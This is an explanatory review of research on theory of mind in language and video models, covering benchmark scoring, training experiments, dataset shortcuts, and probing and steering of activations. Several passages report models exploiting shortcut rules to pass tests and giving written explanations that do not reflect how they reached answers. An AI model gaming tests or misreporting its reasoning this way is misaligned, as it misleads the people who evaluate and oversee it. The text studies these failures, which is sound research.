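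As with other matched pairs, the most informative score is how often a generator succeeds on both prompts for an image. The paper reports 54.2% for Veo, 51.1% for Wan and 50.0% for Kling. The Wan and Kling figures can't cover all the clips. Wan's intention accuracy, for example, is 39.0%, but it would have to be at least 51.1% if Wan succeeded on both prompts for 51.1% of all the images. Perhaps the pair scores leave out clips in which neither expected action occurs.

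Li and colleagues call the main error "omniscient bias", in which the person in the video acts on facts he doesn't know. In the altered stories, language models mostly made the opposite mistake and had characters act on a false belief they no longer had any reason to hold. The prompts in *MindWorldBench* also describe the person's mental state outright, so a generator's mistakes are in turning a belief into behaviour rather than in inferring the belief. This makes the task closer to SimpleToM's question about whether Mary will pay for the mouldy crisps than to Ullman's question about what Sam believes.

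## Whether written explanations support the answers

Models' written explanations are uncertain evidence of whether they worked out what a character saw or just recognised the type of story. A model can write a sound explanation that had nothing to do with its answer, or reach an answer by sound steps that it never writes down. When Claude went wrong about the flower on the chest, its reasoning summary described the story as a "classic false belief task". That seemed to explain the mistake, but the summary may not reflect how Claude reached its answer. The same difficulty affects researchers who grade models' explanations along with their answers, and those who train models on theory-of-mind tests and track changes in the reasoning they write.

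### A score for the answer and its explanation

On PsycheMME, the video benchmark with eight abilities, Hu and colleagues give each response a "verified" score that combines four ratings:

*v* = *a* × *c* × *e* × *l* / 1.2²

Here *a* is the credit for the answer, from 0 to 1, and *c* is 1 if the model gave an informative explanation and 0 if it didn't. The score *e* measures how well the cues in the clip support the explanation, and *l* measures its logical consistency. Both *e* and *l* are 1.2 for the best label, 1.0 for an adequate explanation, 0.8 for a weak one, 0.5 for a contradiction and 0 if there is nothing to rate.

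In their example, a person frowns over a task and asks to finish explaining before anyone helps. Suppose a model correctly answers that a helper should keep listening, but explains that the speaker dislikes being helped. The answer follows from the explanation (*l* = 1.2), but nothing in the scene shows a general dislike of help (*e* = 0.8). The response scores 1 × 1 × 0.8 × 1.2 / 1.44 ≈ 0.67.

A correct answer with an adequate explanation and adequate logic scores 1 / 1.44 ≈ 0.69. A correct answer still scores 0.17 if its explanation contradicts both the clip and itself, and a wrong answer scores zero however good the reasoning. A drop from the ordinary score to the verified score is therefore hard to interpret, and the labels themselves are more informative.

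Among correct answers about when to respond, 49.74% were labeled as having weak or contradicted support, compared with 7.62% of other correct single-choice answers. These figures pool all 17 models and cover 569 correct answers about timing and 10,988 others. In one case, Gemini chose the right strategy but justified it with cues from the wrong part of the clip.

Much of this difference may come from how hard the timing questions are. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among four options. If it gets a share *p* of the questions right, lucky guesses make up (1 − *p*) / (3*p*) of its correct answers, and this fraction grows quickly as *p* falls. The last column of the table applies this formula to the single-choice questions.

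| Ability | Correct (%) | Correct answers with weak or contradicted support (%) | Lucky guesses among correct answers, if models know or guess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding (who did what) | 87.3 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Understanding people's states | 85.0 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Needs | 63.8 | 18.3 | 18.9 |
| Timing | 46.5 | 49.7 | 38.4 |

Real models don't guess evenly, so the close match for needs is partly luck. Still, harder questions should produce more badly explained correct answers, whatever their topic. The second row, which matters most for comparing perception and cognition, shows that models justified their correct answers about people's states at least as well as their correct answers about who did what. If they were reasoning about visible events but matching patterns about minds, one would expect worse explanations for the answers about people's states.

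### Who graded the explanations

Qwen3.8-27B, one of the 17 models tested, graded the explanations, including its own. It compared each explanation with written descriptions of the relevant cues without watching the clips, so it could mark down a model for noticing something real that the descriptions left out. Five psychology experts reviewed 300 of its decisions, and 90.13% of their individual verdicts agreed with the grader. However, the experts saw each decision and its justification before saying whether they agreed, and it is easier to accept a reasonable decision than to reach the same one independently.

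The tests with evidence withheld reveal a more serious problem. Given only the question and options, Qwen3.5-9B kept 89% of its credit after the check on explanations, for a verified score of 57.05. With the video and transcript, it kept 87%. MiniCPM-V4.5 kept 87% without seeing the scene and 83% with it. Both models thus explained scenes they had never seen about as convincingly as scenes they had. The wording of the questions and options presumably gave them enough material. A high support rating therefore shows that an explanation fits the scene, but not that the model got it from the scene.

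The check works better when the question contains fewer clues to the answer. On the 40 questions that depend on earlier meetings with the same person, Qwen kept 90% of its credit when it had the record of those meetings and 59% when it didn't.

The order in which a model writes its answer and explanation also matters. PsycheMME's response format puts the answer first, and Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B with its built-in reasoning switched off, so its explanations could not have produced its answers. They are closer to justifications after the fact, which people also give.

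### Coherent explanations that differ from people's

Kong and colleagues also asked for short explanations on the 200 SIV-Bench questions that models most often got wrong. People scored 74.4% on these questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.5%. A language model rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on several scales, including how closely they agreed with explanations by three crowdworkers.

| Model | Correct (%) | Coherence | Depth | Agreement with human reasoning |
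|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.5 | 4.67 | 3.49 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0 | 4.65 | 3.26 | 3.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.0 | 4.56 | 3.12 | 3.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 24.5 | 4.21 | 3.05 | 2.89 |

GPT-4o mini got seven out of ten questions wrong, but its explanations were nearly as coherent as Gemini's. The coherence of an explanation is evidently a poor guide to whether a model has understood a clip.

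The lower ratings for agreement are partly a result of wrong answers, since a model that picks a different answer will explain it differently. Kong and colleagues found that explanations closer to people's more often came with correct answers, and took this as proof that understanding social situations requires human-like inference. But the same correlation would appear if models reached their answers in a quite different way and then justified them. Comparing only the explanations of correct answers would be more informative, as would rating how well the crowdworkers' explanations agreed with one another.

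In 40% to 54% of the failures, models focused on minor visual details and missed what people considered central, such as a family bond or a long separation. GPT-5.1 often declined to infer anything about someone's background from their appearance, which humans did readily. This may be caution rather than a failure to understand, like GPT-4's reluctance to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new.

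*Social Genome* (Mathur, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning step by step. People watched 272 one-minute videos, answered 1,486 questions and wrote down how they reached each answer, in 5,777 steps altogether. They labelled each step by whether it used something visible, the words spoken or the tone of voice, and marked whether it drew on knowledge from outside the video, as 51% of the steps did. For example, "The woman takes a step back with her mouth wide open" is a visible cue, while "the woman is surprised" also relies on knowing what surprise looks like. These labels separate perception from interpretation within a single answer, which a benchmark that sorts whole questions into categories can't do.

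Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 74.4% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o 71.0% and people 85.3%. The questions come from the second version of Social-IQ. Guo and colleagues trained a small model that scored 63% on that version when given only the answer options, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how models reached their answers.

To compare the steps, Mathur and colleagues turned each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They matched every step in a model's reasoning to the most similar human step and averaged the results:

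*S* = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*e*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)

The *e*ᵢ are the model's *n* steps, the *h*ⱼ are the person's, and the cosine is 1 for identical directions. No model averaged above 0.5. Video-ChatGPT, one of the two least accurate models, had the most human-like steps in most conditions. This is possible because the formula averages only over the steps the model wrote, so a model that writes one obvious step and leaves out the rest can score well.

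Giving models worked examples of human reasoning also had a mixed effect. With a few examples, Gemini used the different kinds of cue in a more human-like order, but its accuracy fell. Each question also has only one human explanation, so nobody knows how similar two people's steps would be. Two people could reach the same conclusion about a quarrel, one from a raised voice and the other from a turned back.

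### What happens to reasoning under training

Training gives researchers more control because they can reward correct answers and check whether the written reasoning also improves. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on video questions like those in PsycheMME. Its ordinary score rose by 24.9 points, but its verified score rose by only 14.4. This result isn't a fair test of its reasoning, because each training example contained only an answer and a single observation, which taught the model to explain little.

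Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller experiment in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 questions about moved objects. Most were in the style of Hi-ToM, a test whose questions nest beliefs inside one another. A first-order question asks where Oliver thinks the tangerine is, while a fourth-order question asks where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks it is. The training questions went up to the third order, and the researchers kept the fourth order for testing.

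They compared reinforcement learning with imitation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes some reasoning and then an answer. It gets one point for using the right format and two for a correct answer, but none for the content of its reasoning. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce the correct answers without any reasoning.

| Model | Fourth order: before (%) | Reinforcement (%) | Imitation (%) | ToMi: before (%) | Reinforcement (%) | Imitation (%) |
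|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| 1.5B | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 54.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| 3B | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 47.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| 7B | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 54.7 | 74.0 | 80.9 |
| 7B, long-text version | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 54.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both worked on fourth-order questions and on the ToMi benchmark, which the models had not trained on. In most cases imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning or better, although it taught no reasoning. But it lowered scores on a set of school mathematics problems to nearly zero, probably because the models had learned to answer without working anything out. Reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged.

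During reinforcement learning, the 7B models kept writing long explanations, while models with 3 billion parameters or fewer wrote less and less as their scores rose. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". The 1.5B model's responses on Hi-ToM shrank by 88.4% as its accuracy rose from 40.67% to 79.17%. On one fourth-order question, the smallest model filled the space for its reasoning with "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions, and then gave the same answer as the largest model.

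GPT-4.1 rated the logic and factual accuracy of the reasoning on fourth-order questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 3B model's rating rose from 0.423 to 0.598 during training, even as its reasoning got shorter. The long-text 7B model's rating rose from 0.515 to 0.717. DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training, got a higher rating than either (0.826) but answered only 58.67% of the questions correctly, compared with 94.50% for the 7B model.

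### Whether the training carries over

If training teaches a model to reason about beliefs, the model should also do better on other tests of belief. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7B model on Hi-ToM, *FANToM*, ExploreToM (a set of generated stories) and combinations of them. Training on *FANToM*'s two-option belief questions raised the score on such questions from 27.0% to 91.5%. The score fell from 43.0% to 40.9% on questions that ask for a list of who knows something in the same conversations. None of the seven trained versions had trained on OpenToM, where they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the original model.

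The results on Hi-ToM itself were stranger:

| Training | First order (%) | Second order (%) | Third order (%) | Fourth order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |

Sarangi and Salam conclude that the trained models exploited patterns in the stories. The models did best on the most deeply nested questions, and the model trained only on those became worse at the simplest ones, whereas a person who can work out what Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks should have no trouble working out what Oliver thinks.

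*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* identifies one such pattern. On Hi-ToM, the rule "name the place where the object was when the first person mentioned in the question left" correctly answers 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. It ignores everyone else in the question. A model that learned it would do well on fourth-order questions without having seen any, as Lu's models and these did. But the model trained only on fourth-order questions must have learned something narrower, because it scored 35% on first-order questions, and the rule should work on most of those.

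To find such rules, the researchers asked a language model to propose them, turned each into a short program, and tested it on unseen questions. They flagged a dataset if a rule beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked for telltale wording. Four of the eight datasets were flagged: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM. Some of the rules are hardly shortcuts. One for ToMi is to name the last container when the question asks where something "really" is, which is how anyone would answer. But the three datasets that Sarangi and Salam trained on are all among these four. Lu and colleagues trained on two of the four and tested on a third, so the successful transfer in their study was between flagged datasets.

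The study then trained a 7B model on OpenToM, where the search had found no such rule, and tested it on two other datasets:

| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM (%) | ToMATO (%) | ExploreToM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| Imitation of answers | 83.1 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 |

By contrast, training on ExploreToM lowered the model's score on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to about 35%, whichever method the researchers used. They conclude that the choice of data largely explains why Lu and colleagues saw no advantage for reasoning. This seems plausible, but the transfer is modest. Reinforcement learning raised the score by nearly 43 points on OpenToM but only 3 on ToMATO, a set of conversations. The 9-point gain on ExploreToM is harder to interpret because it is one of the flagged datasets, where the model could have improved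 by reasoning better or by finding a shortcut.

### A shortcut or unwritten reasoning

When a model writes "reasoning process here" and then answers a fourth-order question correctly, the test may not need the intended reasoning, or the model may have done the reasoning without writing it down. Lu and colleagues favour the first explanation, but say only that the benchmarks may not require *explicit* human-like reasoning. The first explanation is also simpler for Hi-ToM, since a rule that ignores most of the characters gets 99% on its fourth-order questions.

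The case for unwritten reasoning is stronger on OpenToM. The model that had only imitated answers and the model that wrote out its reasoning both scored 95.0% on first-order questions. On second-order questions, the first model scored 77.3% and the one that wrote out its reasoning scored 87.7%. These results could mean that a model can work out one person's belief internally but benefits from writing when it has to keep track of two, or that OpenToM has a shortcut that the search missed and that works mainly on first-order questions.

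*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* also tested reinforcement learning without letting the model write any reasoning, and its OpenToM score fell from 89.1% to 78.7%. The paper presents this as evidence that theory of mind benefits from explicit reasoning. More than half of the difference comes from questions about a character's attitude, such as how Matthew feels when somebody moves his bananas out of reach. The model scored 36% on these without written reasoning, no better than before training, and 76% with it. The imitation-trained model also wrote no reasoning, yet it scored 65%. Written reasoning therefore helps with these questions, but a model can answer most of them correctly without it.

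Even a model that writes its reasoning first may not rely on it. Two experiments tested whether the reasoning at least helps another model. Lu and colleagues gave the long-text 7B model's reasoning to GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. Accuracy was still 77.3% when they removed the final sentence, because it often stated the answer. The 3B model's shorter reasoning raised accuracy to 76.2%, or 55.8% without the final sentence. In the other experiment, an untrained model's OpenToM score rose from 46.4% to 74.7% when it received the trained model's reasoning without the final answer.

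The text therefore contains useful information, although some of that information may be the answer itself. In one of Lu's examples, the 7B model names its final choice of envelope several times before the last sentence. More importantly, a second model can find the answer from a text even if that text did not lead the first model to it.

In some cases, a model's written explanation does not support its answer. In one ToMi story, Ava leaves the dining room and Emily then moves a pumpkin from a basket to a bottle. Asked where Emily thinks Ava will look, the 3B model correctly answered "basket", but it gave a false reason, that the story never mentions the pumpkin being moved. Conversely, in about 15% of the trained model's errors in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, the written logic was correct but the model chose the wrong option.

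A more direct test would be to change a step in a model's own reasoning, for instance by writing that Ava watched Emily move the pumpkin, and see whether the answer changes to "bottle". If it did, the model would be using what it had written. If it didn't, researchers would have to look in the model's internal activity for what determined the answer.

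## Looking for beliefs inside the model

Two models can both give the answer that Nora thinks her keys are in the hall drawer but compute it differently. Altered items can expose a shortcut, but only if somebody thinks of the right alteration, and a model's written reasoning may have had nothing to do with its answer. If a company publishes a model's parameters, researchers can examine the computation directly. This is the closest anyone can get to testing whether a model that gives the same answers as people also computes them the same way, although nobody has a comparable record of the computation in people.

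A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. It updates these numbers in a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations for the last token of a question can reflect events at the start of the story. The model uses those activations to predict the next token.

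Researchers use two main methods to find out what the activations contain. In *probing*, they record activations for many stories and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict something about each story, such as whether a statement is true from Nora's point of view. The usual probe is a weighted sum:

P(true) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns, and σ converts the sum to a probability. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Similarly, nicotine stains show that someone smokes, but washing them off won't make her quit. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers perform an *intervention*, in which they change the activations while the model is running and check whether the answer changes as they predicted.

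### Reading a character's belief and steering it

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) applied both methods to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They took their stories from BigToM, a benchmark built from templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each version comes with a statement about what the pitcher contains. The statement can be true or false in fact and, separately, true or false according to Noor.

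The researchers trained a probe on each attention head in Mistral. Many of the probes could predict whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

That figure suggests that some heads combine what is in the pitcher with what Noor saw. If a head encoded only the facts, a probe would be right about Noor's view half the time. If the head also encoded whether she saw the swap, but separately, a weighted sum could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. However, the probe can't distinguish "what Noor believes" from "what Noor last saw". A network also mixes its inputs in so many ways that a probe may find combinations that don't affect its answer.

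To test whether they do, Zhu and colleagues selected the heads with the best probes and pushed their activations in a chosen direction while the model answered. The most effective direction was the one a joint probe associated with false statements that Noor believes. The table gives scores for questions about her belief.

| Model and steering | True belief (%) | False belief (%) | Both versions right (%) |
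|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Both models improved on false beliefs and got worse on true ones, but only Mistral clearly got better at telling them apart. Steering nearly doubled the share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right and hardly changed DeepSeek's share. DeepSeek got exactly one version right in 61% of stories, up from 46%, as happens when a model gives the same answer whether or not Noor saw the swap. Steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek more likely to contradict the facts.

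*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes from this study that the tested models can appreciate that someone else has a different belief. Mistral's results support this conclusion better than DeepSeek's, though even Mistral needed steering to show the ability. GPT-4 got both versions right 97% of the time without steering.

Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction from the belief questions to questions about what Noor will do. The share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 26% to 33% for Mistral and from 31% to 37% for DeepSeek. We would expect these gains if the models used a common step to answer belief and action questions, but the gains are small.

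### Ten random tokens

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) extended the probing to twelve models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Probes for the facts reached 95% accuracy even in the smallest model. Probes for the character's view were less accurate, at about 80% for Llama-2 13B and 60% for Pythia 12B. They generally did better in larger models and in models further trained to follow instructions. This training raised their accuracy for Llama-2 7B by up to 29 points.

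A probe with thousands of adjustable numbers might memorise its training examples. To check, the researchers shuffled the labels so that there was no real pattern to learn, and accuracy fell to chance. This rules out memorisation as the explanation for the probes' success, but doesn't show that the models use what the probes find.

They then varied the prompt in four ways:

- They put ten random tokens before the statement about the character's belief.
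- They added a belief statement from an unrelated story.
- They specified that the statement referred to the end of the story.
- They stated what the character believed at the start.

Only the last change raised the accuracy of the probes for the character's view. The others generally lowered it, including the third, which should have made the task clearer. Probes for the facts stayed at about 95% or higher throughout. The models' record of events was therefore stable, but their record of the character's view depended on details that should not matter. This fits the uneven results on altered stories, although Ullman's changes affected what the character could know and these changes did not.

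Bortoletto and colleagues also found a stronger way to steer. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the activations for a story followed by the right belief (*c*⁺) and for the same story followed by the wrong one (*c*⁻):

*v* = mean of [*a*(story, *c*⁺) − *a*(story, *c*⁻)]

They added a multiple of *v* to the activations as the model answered. Llama-2 13B-chat then got both versions right for 91% of stories, up from 47%, compared with 59% using Zhu and colleagues' method. On questions that require inferring a belief from an action, its score rose from 31% to 87%, even though *v* came from a different task.

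The researchers interpret *v* as the direction of taking another agent's perspective. But since they built it from right and wrong answers, it may partly represent correctness in general. It also improved answers about control stories in which the event changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the coffee. Some of the weaker models may not have been using the story much even before steering. Without steering, Llama-2 7B scored exactly 44% on all three tasks, for true and false beliefs alike, which suggests it chose by something like the position of the option.

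### How a model finds Bob's beer

Steering shows that some part of the activations affects the answer, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces that process, mostly in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. In one of its stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. If neither can see the other, Bob believes that the bottle contains beer, and the correct answer to what he believes the cup contains is "unknown".

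They propose that the model answers a question about Bob and the bottle as follows:

1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all "first".
2. At the word "beer", it stores the labels for Bob and the bottle together with the label "first drink".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, it copies their labels to the last token of the prompt.
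4. An attention head matches these copies with the ones stored at "beer" and retrieves the label "first drink".
5. The model uses that label in the same way to find the first drink and retrieve the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 *lookbacks*. A lookback works like a cloakroom ticket, with one copy of the number on the coat and another in the owner's pocket. The labels let the model find the right item later, so it doesn't have to prepare an answer to every possible question while it reads.

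The best evidence comes from an experiment with two stories. In the original, the answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the other, it is "tea", the first drink. The researchers ran the model on both and copied the last token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either question. At that stage, the copied activations evidently represented "the first drink".

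They tested the other steps with similar swaps. The middle column gives the layers at which the predicted change appeared.

| Activations swapped | Layers | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last token: the word itself | After 56 | To the other story's drink |
| Last token: "first" or "second" drink | 34–52 | To the other drink in the same story |
| Drink words: labels for character, container and drink | 33–38 | To the other drink in the same story |
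| Character and container words, with the drink words held fixed | 20–34 | To the other drink in the same story |

The researchers drew the names, containers and drinks from lists of 103, 21 and 23. A swap in the middle layers produced an answer that one would expect only if the model was tracking position, not if it had memorised stories. Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern, but the researchers lacked the computing power to swap anything smaller than whole sets of activations in these two models.

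However, this part of the mechanism would work equally well for a perception question such as "What did Bob put in the bottle?", so it is not specific to minds. The model links people, objects and properties systematically, and can use those links to answer questions about beliefs when each character knows only about their own container.

### When Bob can see Carla

When the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model has to infer what Bob believes from what he can see. He should now know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues think that the model handles this with a third lookback. It creates a label for Bob being able to see Carla, keeps one copy at the sentence that says so and carries another forward to the question. When the two copies match, the model retrieves information about Carla and adds what she knows to what Bob knows.

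To test this, they took a story in which the character in question could not see the other, so the answer was "unknown", and copied in activations from a version in which he could. Between layers 10 and 23, replacing only the activations for the sentence about who can see whom made the model answer as if he had the knowledge. After layer 31, replacing only those for the question and answer tokens had the same effect. Between layers 24 and 30, they had to replace both, as one would expect if the two copies of the label have to match at that stage. Because the story had only two characters, the researchers could not establish exactly what information the model retrieves, but they suspect it is Carla's label.

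This mechanism comes closer than any probe does to the inference that Povinelli and Vonk doubted anyone could demonstrate in chimpanzees. Information about what Bob can see changes what the model treats as known to him, through an intermediate step. But the same steps could carry out a rule like Perner's, about who was present for which events, without any concept of belief.

The stories also make the inference easier than most benchmarks do. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or can observe, and that the answer is otherwise "unknown", so the model has to apply a rule it has just read. The characters are sometimes ignorant but never mistaken, because nobody changes the contents of a container after it is filled. The researchers chose models that did well on the task and analysed only the stories those models got right. When they added a third character,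 container and drink, all three models still did well if nobody could see anyone else, but none reliably solved the version with information about who could see whom.

To check whether the mechanism operates elsewhere, they repeated some of the swaps with BigToM, which includes characters with false beliefs. The changes appeared at similar layers, but the model stored the same kinds of label in different parts of its activations than before. It may therefore have learned the same procedure several times for different kinds of text, and we can't assume it has done so for every kind. Ullman's transparent containers would be a good test, because the bottle and cup here are always opaque and the model never has to infer from clear glass that Carla can see the beer.

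### Belief against reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* examines how models with 7 to 14 billion parameters handle a character's false belief. In one example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. The researchers looked for the smallest part of the activations that controls the colour in the answer, and found that the model uses the same part for questions about Anna's belief and questions about reality. The part they identified from belief questions also changed answers about reality, with 87% to 95% of its usual effect.

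The researchers found the distinction between belief and reality at the end of the question instead. They took a small part of the activations there from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour, and copied it into the question about the cup. The answer switched from red to blue in all 90 test items for each model, and never to the colour in the other sentence. The copied part therefore seems to select whose view the model reports, without carrying the colour. Removing it from OLMo-2 7B lowered accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to 0%, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

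The study also shows that a probe can point to the wrong part of the model. At the colour word, a probe identified with 100% accuracy whether the word belonged to the clause about Anna's belief or the one about reality. Yet swapping the part of the activations that controls the colour there affected both kinds of answer almost equally. The activations at that word contained the distinction, but the model selected its answer elsewhere.

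When the text didn't state a character's belief, the model had to infer it from which of two painters the character saw. Changing the painter changed the answer in about 99% of these cases. The researchers did not locate that inference inside the model. Their evidence also comes from a few sentence templates, mostly about colours. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 only by their answers, because outsiders can't change the activations of models whose parameters are secret.

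Whether these representations count as beliefs is partly a philosophical question. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) apply four criteria from the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein: an internal state should track the truth, influence behaviour, fit coherently with related states, and work the same way across subjects. They tested what models themselves treat as true, not what characters believe, and found strong results for truth-tracking and influence on behaviour but only moderate coherence. The lookback experiments provide good evidence that models' representations of characters' beliefs influence behaviour. These representations seem less consistent across subjects, since Llama stores the same kinds of label differently for two sets of short stories.

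### Models that watch a video

In multimodal models, the evidence so far comes mainly from probes and steering. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with accompanying text, built for such experiments. In each video, two characters move around a grid with three rooms. When one of them closes a door, she can't see what happens on the other side. The researchers chose this simple world because, in footage of ordinary rooms, it is often unclear whether a person noticed an object such as a plate.

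Researchers used the GridToM benchmark to train probes on the attention heads of LLaVA-Next-Video, a model with 7 billion parameters. Many heads from the middle layers onwards distinguished correct from incorrect accounts of a character's belief, while the early layers did not. The researchers take this as evidence that the model has theory of mind. But the text in GridToM supplies each character's perspective, so the model did not need to work out from the picture who saw what. The correct label also requires both the right perspective and the right belief, so it is hard to tell which of the two a head has detected.

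*Video-Only ToM* removes the text descriptions and uses first-person footage of real activities, with questions about the camera wearer's goals, beliefs and next actions. It also tries to separate perception from reasoning inside the model. For perception, the researchers altered the frames slightly to make the model answer wrongly and trained probes to distinguish altered from clean video. For reasoning, they kept the video the same and trained probes to distinguish right from wrong answers. The probes could detect altered video from many attention heads across the layers, largely the same ones for all three kinds of question. The heads that separated right from wrong answers were mostly in the middle layers, and their activations differed between questions about goals, beliefs and actions.

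This is the closest internal counterpart to the benchmarks' distinction between perception and cognition, but only a rough one. Detecting an altered frame differs from noticing a glance or a closed door. A probe that separates right from wrong answers may respond to how plausible an answer is, which a model can often judge without the video. Steering both sets of heads improved the model's answers, which shows that the heads affect those answers but not that the model represents what the wearer believes.

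*ToM4AI 2026*, the workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), includes two related studies, one of attention in vision-language models faced with ambiguous remarks and one of how emotional processing contributes to theory of mind in language models. For film, a convincing experiment would resemble the one with Bob and Carla. Researchers would replace the activations for a few frames in which Nora looks through the kitchen window with those for frames in which she looks away, then check whether the model's answer about her keys changes from the jar to the drawer.
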